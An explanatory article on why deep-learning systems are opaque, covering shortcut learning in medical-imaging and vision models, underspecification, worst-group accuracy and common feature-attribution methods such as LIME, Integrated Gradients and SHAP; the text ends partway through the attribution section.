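# Why deep-learning systems often cannot say which inputs drive their outputs, and what this means for documenting their limits

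## What it means to ask which inputs drive an output

A deep-learning system is a computer program that uses a neural network to turn an input, such as an X-ray image or a typed question, into an output. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers using a large collection of examples; no programmer chooses them. Deep-learning systems now grade medical images, assess loan applications and write software, often very well, but their developers have great difficulty saying which input factors a given output depended on. An input factor is any aspect of the input that could change the output, such as a region of pixels, a word or the type of scanner. Even the researchers who design such models do not fully understand how they work, according to MIT News' *Explained*. The behaviour of general-purpose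 AI models is often difficult to predict, "even for developers", according to the International AI Safety Report 2026, as quoted in Computer Weekly.

A developer who cannot name the factors behind a system's output will also struggle to document when people should stop trusting the system. A medical device's instructions for use should include that information, as should an AI company's published description of a model.

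### How a network computes, and how training sets its weights

A network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed "activation function" (a common one replaces every negative number with zero). For a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₖ:

output = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + b)

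Here σ is the activation function, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. In an X-ray classifier, the first layer receives the brightness of each pixel, and the last layer produces a number between 0 and 1, which the developer treats as a probability of disease. The architecture is the number and arrangement of the neurons. It allows a family of functions, and the weights determine which one the network computes.

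Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search through that family. The developer supplies examples together with their right answers, and a loss function that measures how far an output lies from the right answer (the square of the difference, for instance). For every weight, the training program calculates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. It then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

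new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × (slope of the loss with respect to wᵢ)

The learning rate, ε, sets the size of the step. After many steps, the developer measures the network's performance on a test set of examples held back from training, and usually deploys the network if it does well.

This rule doesn't refer to lungs or illness, so training can turn any pixel pattern that lowers the loss into a learned feature, whether or not the pattern matches a human concept. The slope for one weight also depends on the current values of all the others, so each weight ends up fitted to the rest and has no meaning by itself. Many different lists of weights also compute the same function. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) notes that ten interchangeable elements in a layer can be ordered in more than 3.5 million ways. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) distinguishes two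 senses of transparency. A network is fully transparent as mathematics, since anyone who has the file can look up every number. But the resulting expression generally cannot be understood in terms of the thing it is supposed to describe.

### A score whose reasons one can look up

In older scoring systems, it is clear which inputs drive the output. A credit scorecard, for example, is a linear model, meaning it adds up separate points for separate facts about the applicant. In a sample card from *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021), an applicant whose external risk estimate is 65.5 or higher gets 25.44 points, whatever the rest of the application contains. The card therefore lists how much each fact contributes to the score.

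In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the principal reasons, and if it used a scoring system, those reasons must be factors the system scored. The official commentary of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), *Comment for 1002.9*, describes one acceptable way to find them. For each factor, the lender takes the average points of applicants who only just passed and subtracts the refused applicant's points. It then names the factors with the largest shortfall. The refusal letter in the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) lists four reasons, including "insufficient bank references" and the number of recent inquiries on the applicant's credit report.

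The same subtraction fails when the effect of one input depends on another. Søgaard gives a toy rule that outputs 1 for red cylinders and blue boxes, and 0 for red boxes and blue cylinders. Changing blue to red raises the output from 0 to 1 for a cylinder and lowers it from 1 to 0 for a box. Averaged over both shapes, the effect of colour is zero, even though changing the colour always changes the output. Neural networks can represent such dependences among thousands of inputs at once, and any method that gives each input a score needs a rule for dividing up the joint effects. Lenders already face this problem. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* warns that machine-learning models may base decisions on "complex interrelationships", which makes specific reasons harder to state.

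Accurate models are not always this hard to interpret. In *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) report that a credit model built from readable subscales was as accurate as neural networks. But credit data come in named columns, such as income or length of residence, while images come as pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a loan officer or a radiologist.

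### The chest X-ray classifier and the hospital tag

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a system ranks a randomly chosen positive X-ray above a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). A network trained on X-rays from both places scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same places, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana.

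This seems to be largely because of where the films came from. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films and 1.2% of the NIH films. A rule that ranked films only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861. Recognising the hospital could therefore help a great deal in predicting pneumonia, and it was easy to do. A second network, trained to name the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the films from each one. Heatmaps of that network showed strong responses to the corners of the image and to a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right.

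Popular retellings tend to confuse the network that identified hospitals with the one that classified pneumonia. The token heatmaps come from the first network and show only that the token reveals the hospital. An experiment by Zech and colleagues gives better evidence about the pneumonia classifier. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When pneumonia rates were equal at both, the network scored 0.739 on films from the two hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 and 0.641. So pneumonia networks do use a film's origin when origin predicts disease, but it is still unclear which mark of origin they use. The token was not necessary for identifying the hospital. The researchers divided each NIH film into 49 regions, and on average about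 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Later work has found similar dependences in classifiers for other diseases and in newer kinds of model. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reported that COVID-19 classifiers gave weight to left-right markers and the corners of the image. *RoentMod* (2025) found that chest X-ray models, including large general-purpose ones, raised their estimate for one disease when signs of an unrelated disease were present. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) found that when such a model separated normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the concepts it relied on most was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

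### What produced it, what it relies on, where it fails

"Which inputs drive the output?" can mean several things. A doctor reading one film wants to know what in that film produced the number. Specialists call the answer a local explanation. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour as a whole. It needs to know how much the output depends, across all films, on the lungs and how much on marks that show where a film came from. The hospital also needs to know where the system will fail, and neither kind of explanation is enough to establish that.

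On a film with very obvious pneumonia, the lung region may account for the whole output, so a correct local explanation would not reveal that the system depends on hospital marks in less obvious cases. Depending on these marks raised the score on pooled films from the two original hospitals, but it became a weakness under distribution shift, that is, when the films in use differed from the films in training and testing. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) examined one such difference, whether the beam passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front, and found that a classifier trained to be insensitive to it did better at outside hospitals.

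Zech and colleagues describe a case in which even an outside test might not reveal the harm. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so many X-rays of collapsed lungs show a tube. A network that detected tubes could score well at any hospital that follows this practice, but miss a collapsed lung in a patient who has just arrived in the emergency department and has no tube yet. X-rays of collapsed lungs without a tube form a slice, a subset of inputs that share a condition. If the system fails on that slice and the developer has not noticed, the slice is a blind spot.

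A developer can also learn that a system fails without learning why. The Indiana result supports a reliability limit, a boundary beyond which the measured performance no longer holds. The figure of 0.931 applies to pooled films from NIH and Mount Sinai and should not be carried over to other hospitals, or even to either of these two alone. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai films and 0.733 on NIH films, probably because a film's hospital of origin no longer helped to separate the patients. The Indiana figure is less precise (it rests on 39 positive films, with a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885), but it is no worse than these. Much of the apparent drop in Indiana therefore came from losing the advantage that hospital origin gave on the pooled films, which had little to do with reading lungs.

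### Two kinds of opacity

Søgaard distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. It is inference-opaque when experts who examine it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, its parameters (the weights and constants) resulted from the training data. The X-ray classifier is inference-opaque, so nobody can tell from its weights whether the token affects its output, and training-opaque, so nobody can say which films caused that effect.

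Writers have blamed opacity on five properties of networks. Søgaard tests each property by adding it to a small model that everybody finds transparent, such as a short flowchart of if-then rules, and checking whether the model becomes opaque. He finds that size causes inference-opacity, since nobody can follow a flowchart with a million branches. He rejects nonlinearity as a cause, using the example of a chain of two threshold rules that returns x up to 15, 4x + 3 between 15 and 30, and 12x + 19 above that, which a reader can work out with a pencil. He also rejects continuity (the use of smoothly varying numbers in place of discrete symbols) and instrumentality (the use of internal quantities with no fixed meaning). For training-opacity he accepts only incrementality, which means that training uses small batches and the result depends on their order. Even a network with two parameters is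 training-opaque on this account, because thousands of examples have adjusted each parameter in an order that nobody recorded.

The argument against blaming opacity on nonlinearity is convincing for small models, but less so for large ones. A linear model with a million inputs is too large to hold in mind, but anyone can still look up what a single input contributed to its score, which is not possible in a network of the same size. Søgaard grants that interdependence adds to a network's complexity and that he has no proof that size is the only source of inference-opacity. For the narrower problem of identifying which inputs drove an output, size and interaction together seem a better explanation than size alone.

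Søgaard thinks that a complete record of training would make its history accessible, though enormous to summarise. Stein and Raidl are less hopeful. They use "learning opacity" for a broader failure to understand how the weights develop during training, and they argue that it persists even when researchers have the algorithm, settings, data and code. They cite, among other evidence, an older experiment in which a modest change to the random distribution of the starting weights shifted the test error by up to 12%. Researchers can replay such a run exactly and still be unable to predict how different starting weights would change the result.

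### What a developer does know

None of this means that developers work in the dark. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that there is nothing mysterious about how people train networks, and that beginners often program the procedure themselves as an exercise. Zech and colleagues could state all of the following with certainty:

- The architecture: a standard design called DenseNet-121, with 6,963,081 parameters, which took images shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels.
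- The training procedure: starting weights from a network trained on ordinary photographs, a learning rate of 0.01 that fell tenfold after each pass without improvement, and a rule for when to stop.
- The training data in bulk: how many films came from each hospital, the patients' average age, and how often each diagnosis occurred.
- The test scores, for each combination of training and test hospitals.

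Researchers can have all the inputs in bulk and still miss differences between them. The Mount Sinai emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer than the inpatient wards did, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency films with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A network told films from the two departments apart without error. The researchers had all these images from the start, but they noticed the difference only when they later went through films by hand.

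Zech and colleagues did not know which marks their pneumonia network used, so they could not have disclosed them. Disclosure can help the people a system affects when a developer has the answer and keeps it private. The literature on opacity often uses one word for both situations. A list of sources of opacity by the sociologist Jenna Burrell, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) repeats, includes corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and complexity of the system. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, sorts cases by who lacks the knowledge: the people a system affects, the analysts who study it, or analysts who could not possibly find out. When a company publishes neither its training data nor its test results by hospital, an outsider cannot tell which of these cases applies.

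## How training settles on features nobody chose

Zech and colleagues could describe every step of their training procedure, but no step specified which parts of an X-ray the network should use. The network came to depend on which hospital an X-ray came from because of the training examples and the training rule, which is to minimize the average error on those examples. Training this way sometimes makes a network depend on a spurious feature, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

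### From average error to a learned dependence

The standard rule has the name empirical risk minimisation. In the form that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give it, training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss:

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) × [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

Here θ is the full set of weights, n is the number of training examples, and ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on example i, which has input xᵢ and correct answer yᵢ. Each example counts equally in the average. Two sets of weights with the same average loss are equally good by this rule, whatever features they use.

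An invented case shows what follows. A developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from two hospitals, 500 with pneumonia and 500 without. One hospital places a metal tag on its patients, and it treats most of the pneumonia cases. Guessing "pneumonia" whenever the tag is present gives the right answer for 95% of the films, among the ill and the healthy alike. Guessing from signs in the lungs gives the right answer for 90%, since some pneumonias are faint and some healthy lungs look cloudy. If the two kinds of mistake occur independently, the films divide like this:

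| Guess from the tag | Guess from the lungs | Films |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 |
| right | wrong | 95 |
| wrong | right | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 |

Following the tag produces 50 mistakes and following the lungs produces 100, so training favours the tag. Using both would not reduce the number of mistakes. Lung signs can change a decision only where they contradict the tag, which happens on 140 films, and the tag is right on 95 of those. The best estimate of the probability of pneumonia is 68% for a tagged film with clear lungs and 32% for an untagged film with cloudy lungs. With a cut-off at 50%, the decision always follows the tag, and the lung signs affect only the estimated probability.

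The developer then sells the system to a hospital that uses no tags, so it classifies every patient there as healthy. If half of them have pneumonia, its accuracy is 50%, while a network that used the lungs would still be 90% accurate. (If only 1% had pneumonia, accuracy would be 99% although the system missed every case, so accuracy means little when the classes are unbalanced.) The outputs still rank cloudy lungs above clear ones, so AUC, which measures ranking alone, would fall only from 0.99 to 0.90. A developer who knew about the tag could repair the system by lowering the cut-off to 20%. A developer who had tested it only on films from the original two hospitals would have seen 95% accuracy and had no reason to change the cut-off.

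### Easy features can win over better ones

In that example, the tag predicted the label better than the lungs did. Networks can also come to depend on a less predictive feature if it is easier to extract. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input).

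In one study, researchers generated artificial datasets with two hidden quantities. The core quantity indicated the right label 90% of the time. The shortcut quantity did so less often, but the researchers could multiply its signal by any factor. The two were correlated, so even an ideal statistical classifier would use the shortcut somewhat. The researchers therefore measured how much more the network used it than the ideal classifier did. When the shortcut was 64 times as strong as the core quantity and right 85% of the time, networks used it more than the ideal classifier did, and the excess grew with the number of layers.

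ResNet-18, a standard image network, gave a similar result when it had to classify images of a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied too much on the circle when the circle was larger, even when the square's colour was the better guide. This may be why image networks so often depend on the background, which usually fills more of a photograph than the object does.

Many researchers use the term simplicity bias for the tendency to learn simple features and neglect complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme form of it in experiments where several features each predicted the label perfectly. Shuffling the simplest feature's values across inputs lowered the networks' AUC to about 0.5, while shuffling all the more complex features left it at 1.00, so the networks had learned nothing usable from the complex features. Morwani, Batra and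 colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that demonstrations of this kind used partly artificial data, such as coloured handwritten digits, because features are easier to define there. The effect may be less extreme in ordinary photographs, where features overlap and none predicts the label perfectly.

A mathematical account of why some features win comes from Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*. They study linear networks, which have no activation function, and split the training error into separate patterns. Each pattern i has a number λᵢ that sets how fast training removes its error:

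error left in pattern i after time t = e^(−ελᵢt) × error at the start

If one pattern's λ is ten times another's, training has removed 65% of the first pattern's error by the time it has removed 10% of the second's. Lim and colleagues prove that patterns shared by a large share of the training examples have a large λ, so when 95% of the waterbirds in a dataset appear in front of water, the network learns the water early.

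Speed alone would not matter if training simply continued until the slower patterns caught up. But the final network depends more on the common patterns too. Suppose the examples form clusters that lie in unrelated directions. For a cluster that holds a share π of the examples, lies at a distance m from the origin, and belongs to data with an average spread of s², the final weight is

w = πm / (s² + πm²)

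With m and s² both equal to 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples gets a weight of 0.31 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.05. The smaller cluster gets less weight because real examples vary within each cluster. If they were almost identical (s² near 0), both weights would be close to 1.

Lim and colleagues prove these results only for linear networks, though their experiments with ResNet-18 are consistent with them. Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias towards available features, but the two results are compatible because Hermann and colleagues changed the strength of a feature's signal, while Lim and colleagues changed the number of examples that carry it. A hospital tag can have both advantages, since it is bright, always looks the same and appears on thousands of films.

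### How an average conceals a failing group

Sagawa and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to measure this kind of dependence. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. The two bird types and two backgrounds give four groups of images. The researchers reported both average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group the network classifies least accurately. They did the same for two existing datasets, CelebA (celebrity portraits) and MultiNLI (sentence pairs). In MultiNLI, words such as "never" tend to appear when the sentences contradict each other.

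| Dataset and task | Training examples | Smallest group | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: waterbird or landbird | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| CelebA: blond or dark hair | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| MultiNLI: how two sentences relate | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with a negation word | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so a network could misclassify four in ten of them and lose less than half a percentage point of average accuracy.

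Training on the exceptions did not correct the networks either. Accuracy on the training images was at least 99.9% even in the worst group, so the networks had fitted the rare examples without learning anything that carried over to new ones. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives the same explanation, that a network can easily overfit a handful of exceptions while keeping the shortcut for everything else.

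Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to minimise the average loss of the worst group instead of the overall average. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy rose to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA, because a network that fits every training example already has almost no loss in any group. When they added a strong penalty on large weights, which prevents a perfect fit, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, while average accuracy stayed above 93%. The same kind of network can therefore learn to recognise a duck on grass, but minimising the overall average loss does not require this.

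This remedy requires a group label for every training image, so the developer must already know about the shortcut. Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available in practice. The held-out data that developers use to choose between models usually contain the same shortcut as the training data, with too few exceptions to make the choice reliable. Finding failing slices that nobody has named is a separate problem.

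### How shortcuts get into the data

"Biased data" covers several different faults, and fixing one of them does nothing for the others.

If the training data contain no examples from a group, that group adds no term to the average, and training puts no direct limit on what the network does with it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from genetics, using a linear model. The researchers built 1,000 versions of a score that predicts pressure inside the eye from a person's DNA, using data mostly from British participants. Many DNA variants occur together so regularly that one can replace another in the score, and each version used a different selection. All the versions did about equally well on new British participants. Among participants whom the researchers classed as non-British, the results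 varied far more, and a version's rank in the British test only weakly predicted its rank in this group (a correlation of 0.135, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

The labels may be systematically wrong. Zech and colleagues took them from a program that read the radiologists' reports, not from a verified diagnosis for each film. For Mount Sinai, the program counted a film as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The labels from the other two hospital systems were stricter. The Mount Sinai patients were probably sicker as well, but part of the gap in pneumonia rates between the hospitals may reflect this difference in labeling. A network trained on such labels partly learns how a hospital's radiologists write their reports, and this raises its test score because the test labels come from the same program.

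The target may be a proxy, a quantity that developers train the model to predict because the one of interest is not on record. The best-known example comes from a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of software that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future health costs as a stand-in for illness. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated how ill Black patients were. Perfectly accurate cost records or better cost predictions would not have corrected this.

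Finally, a marker may enter the data by accident. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied strongly on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn around the lesions they considered cancerous, so the network was relying on their judgement. A lesion that no doctor has examined yet has no ink around it. The negation words in MultiNLI are similar, since people paid to write contradictory sentences for the dataset often just added "not" or "never".

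### Three studies from 2018 and 2019

Three studies measured the effect of such markers, which had until then been a theoretical worry. The pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues used 158,323 films in all, and its experiment with unequal pneumonia rates tested milder imbalances as well as the extreme one. Even with rates of 9% at Mount Sinai and 1% at NIH, the network's AUC was 0.860 on films from those two hospitals and 0.650 on films from Indiana. Reversing the imbalance, so that almost all the pneumonia was at NIH, made little difference, with AUCs of 0.849 and 0.683.

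They also set the cut-off of the network trained on the natural mixture of films so that it would catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases, as a screening tool should. It then wrongly flagged 29% of the patients without pneumonia on the pooled films and 77% in Indiana, and on the NIH films alone it did no better. Training on a single hospital's films would not have been a safe alternative, because pneumonia rates also differed between the two Mount Sinai departments whose films a network could tell apart. Among patients who had portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, against 32.8% in the emergency department.

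Soon afterwards, several members of the same team asked how much of a network's score remains once such circumstances no longer predict the disease. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. Fractures appeared in 3% of the X-rays. They also had 5 patient traits for each X-ray, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 facts about the hospital's process, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. Models that used only the image predicted all of these better than chance. They identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00 and fractures with 0.78.

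The researchers then changed the test set. They kept all 207 films with a fracture and chose an equal number or so without one, in four ways:

- With films chosen at random, the AUC was 0.77.
- With films from patients of similar age and sex, it was 0.76.
- With films from patients who were similar in all five traits, it was 0.67.
- With films that were also similar in the hospital's process, it was 0.52, no better than chance (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58).

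Facts about the hospital's process predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without any image. The image model seems to have recovered some of these facts from the pixels and used them instead of the fracture. A doctor who receives the score and then considers the patient's age and recent fall therefore counts the same evidence twice.

This is strong evidence about one model, but weaker evidence about hip-fracture networks in general. The researchers took a network trained on everyday photographs, reduced its response to each film to ten numbers, and fitted a simple model to those. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers, so the reduction was unlikely to preserve a thin fracture line. When they repeated the matching with a model by William Gale and colleagues from Australia, its AUC stayed at 0.99. That model was trained on about twice as many films, and a much higher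 share of them showed fractures (12%). It also cropped each film to the hip joint, which removes marks near the edge. However, the Australian records contained fewer facts about each patient, so the test was easier to pass.

The third study, *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), is named after a horse that appeared to answer arithmetic questions but was responding to cues unrelated to the sums. It examined two very accurate classifiers on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For one of them, heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to the answer "horse" highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This famous example involves an older method called Fisher vectors,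 not a deep network. The deep network in the same study responded to the horse and rider, and cutting out the tag made almost no difference to its output.

The deep network also used a shortcut, recognising aeroplanes partly by the padding around the photographs. It accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of each photograph, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. The researchers missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 types of object. They found it only when a program grouped the heatmaps by similarity, and they then confirmed that changing the padding strongly affected the output.

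### Equal scores, different features

In the invented pneumonia example, the data favoured the tag, so any successful training run would have produced a model that used it. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, and they argue that many failures in practice come instead from underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that score equally well on held-out data from the same source. Suppose the tag and the lungs had each been right for 95% of the films. Relying on either would give the same score, so something arbitrary, such as the random starting weights, would determine which one the model used.

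A standard epidemic model illustrates the idea. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Data from the first weeks reveal only this difference. A β of 1.2 with a D of 1 day and a β of 0.25 with a D of 20 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. But about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case, and about 48% in the second.

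To see whether real systems behave this way, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network repeatedly on the same data, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then gave each copy the usual test and a stress test, which checks behaviour the usual test does not cover.

Fifty copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 averaged 75.9% on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not help predict its score on the pixelated ones.

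Ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on images from a camera type absent from training than on the standard test. Two of the copies gave almost equally well-calibrated probabilities for the four familiar camera types, yet differed clearly on the fifth. (There were only 287 images from that camera, but the researchers checked that the small sample did not explain the difference.)

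The clearest evidence that copies of a model rely on different features comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. D'Amour and colleagues trained its large version, with 340 million parameters, five times from scratch. They then adapted each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 resulting models did about equally well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their scores and human judgements.

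The stress test compared sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking". For each profession, the researchers calculated how much closer the model placed its sentence to the one about a woman than to the one about a man, then correlated this difference with the real share of women in that profession. The correlation was about 0.3 for some copies of the model and 0.7 for others. Some copies had therefore learned a much stronger link between gender and profession, and their scores on the ordinary test did not reliably show which ones.

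A test score therefore cannot show which features a network depends on. A finding about one training run also may not hold for the next. If a developer finds that a model depends little on gender and then retrains it on the same data, that finding does not apply to the new model unless the developer examines it too.

This is in some tension with the work on simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues describe a bias towards shortcuts as an inevitable consequence of nonlinear networks, while D'Amour and colleagues conclude from the BERT experiments that the architecture does not force a model to use a particular shortcut. They can both be right, because Hermann and colleagues report averages over ten training runs, and individual runs can still differ widely. A developer can therefore expect shortcuts without being able to predict which ones a particular run will produce.

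### Shortcuts in larger and newer models

Much of this evidence comes from networks that are small by current standards, which leaves open whether larger models still have the problem. In language, the oldest examples come from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, recall that models learned to answer correctly on popular datasets from only one of the two sentences, which should be impossible. Researchers discovered this by trial and error and later found ways to remove the shortcut from models or from the data. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of shortcuts across many fields, lists patterns in the prompt as the typical shortcut for large language models. Neither paper measures whether language models have come to rely less on shortcuts as they have grown.

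There is more direct evidence for models that answer questions about images. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 spurious patterns from realistic questions about images and tested 15 large vision-language models on them. Even the best models available at the time often relied on these patterns. One consequence, according to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), is that such models still report objects that are not in the picture, partly because their training images repeatedly showed those objects against the same backgrounds.

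*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) examines the effect of scale across 194 public models. Most are CLIP models, which classify an image by finding the caption that matches it best. The paper reports each model's average accuracy on ImageNet and its worst-group accuracy on two datasets with known shortcuts, CelebA and UrbanCars. In CelebA, the shortcut is gender. UrbanCars has two shortcuts, because its makers pasted city cars and country cars onto city or country backgrounds and added a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow.

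Larger models did better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy. The correlation was 0.48 for the worst group in CelebA and 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, for the worst group in UrbanCars. These correlations also reflect other differences between large and small models, so Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size. The larger model was better on ImageNet in 25 of them. On UrbanCars it was better in 12 and worse in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 percentage points.

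The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on images where the background and the second object both matched the car, and 0.16 where both conflicted with it. Larger models therefore seem to gain partly by making better use of context, which does not help when the context is misleading. A developer who picks a model by its average accuracy may get one that does badly on some groups of images. Three models that scored between 83% and 85% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4%, 73.6% and 31.2% on UrbanCars.

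The largest of these models had 3.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, and none of the models tested reasons step by step before answering. The results show that making this type of model bigger has not removed its shortcuts, but they do not show whether the strongest models of 2026 still rely on shortcuts.

More training data helped more consistently than larger models. The correlation between training-set size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.41, and it was 0.54 for images in which both shortcuts were misleading. One plausible reason is that a larger collection of web images contains more exceptions, such as country cars on city streets, and each exception raises the average training loss of a model that relies on the shortcut.

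Sarridis and colleagues also recommend selecting data carefully. They report that models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on UrbanCars, against 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size, and they attribute the gap to curation alone. That seems too strong, because the two averages come from different kinds of model. They also report a closer comparison, between a pool of about a billion captioned images and a filtered selection of similar size from the same source. Filtering raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 52.7% to 81.1%, but on UrbanCars both versions averaged 62.0%. The filter kept images whose captions matched them well, but a caption can match a picture of a truck on a farm without helping a model separate the truck from the farm.

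## How attribution methods divide an output among its inputs

Developers can't tell which features a network depends on from its weights or its test score, so they often use feature attribution. A feature attribution method takes a trained network and one input, and scores each part of the input by its share in the output. For images, developers usually draw the scores as a heatmap, like the ones that drew attention to the source tag on photographs of horses.

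When inputs interact, each attribution method uses its own rule to divide their joint effects among them, so two methods can give very different scores for the same output.

### Four common methods

The gradient is the simplest. Software calculates how fast the output f changes when each input moves slightly away from its current value:

score of input i = slope of f with respect to xᵢ, measured at x

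Training calculates gradients for the weights in the same way. Gradients can differ sharply between almost identical images, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

LIME works without access to the weights. The software makes many variants of the input with some parts switched off, for instance by covering patches of an image or deleting words, and runs the network on each. It then fits a linear model to the outputs, choosing the numbers a₀ to aₚ that minimise

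sum over all variants z of closeness(z) × [f(z) − (a₀ + a₁z₁ + … + aₚzₚ)]²

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present in the variant and 0 if it is absent, and a₁ to aₚ are the scores. Variants that resemble the original get more weight.

Integrated Gradients compares the input with a baseline b, a reference input such as an all-black image:

score of input i = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × average slope of f with respect to xᵢ on the straight line from b to x

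*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) explains that slopes are averaged because the slope at a single point can be close to zero even when the input has a strong influence, a problem known as saturation. For example, if a network's output has levelled off at 0.99, slightly weakening the evidence that produced it may not change the output.

SHAP adapts a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Starting with every input absent, the software adds the inputs one at a time and records how much the output changes as each one arrives. The score is the average change over every possible order:

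score of input i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The value v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are present. The software usually estimates it by filling in the absent inputs from a baseline. An exact calculation covers all 2ᵖ sets of inputs, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes. With 30 inputs, there are more than a billion sets, so the software generally works from a sample.

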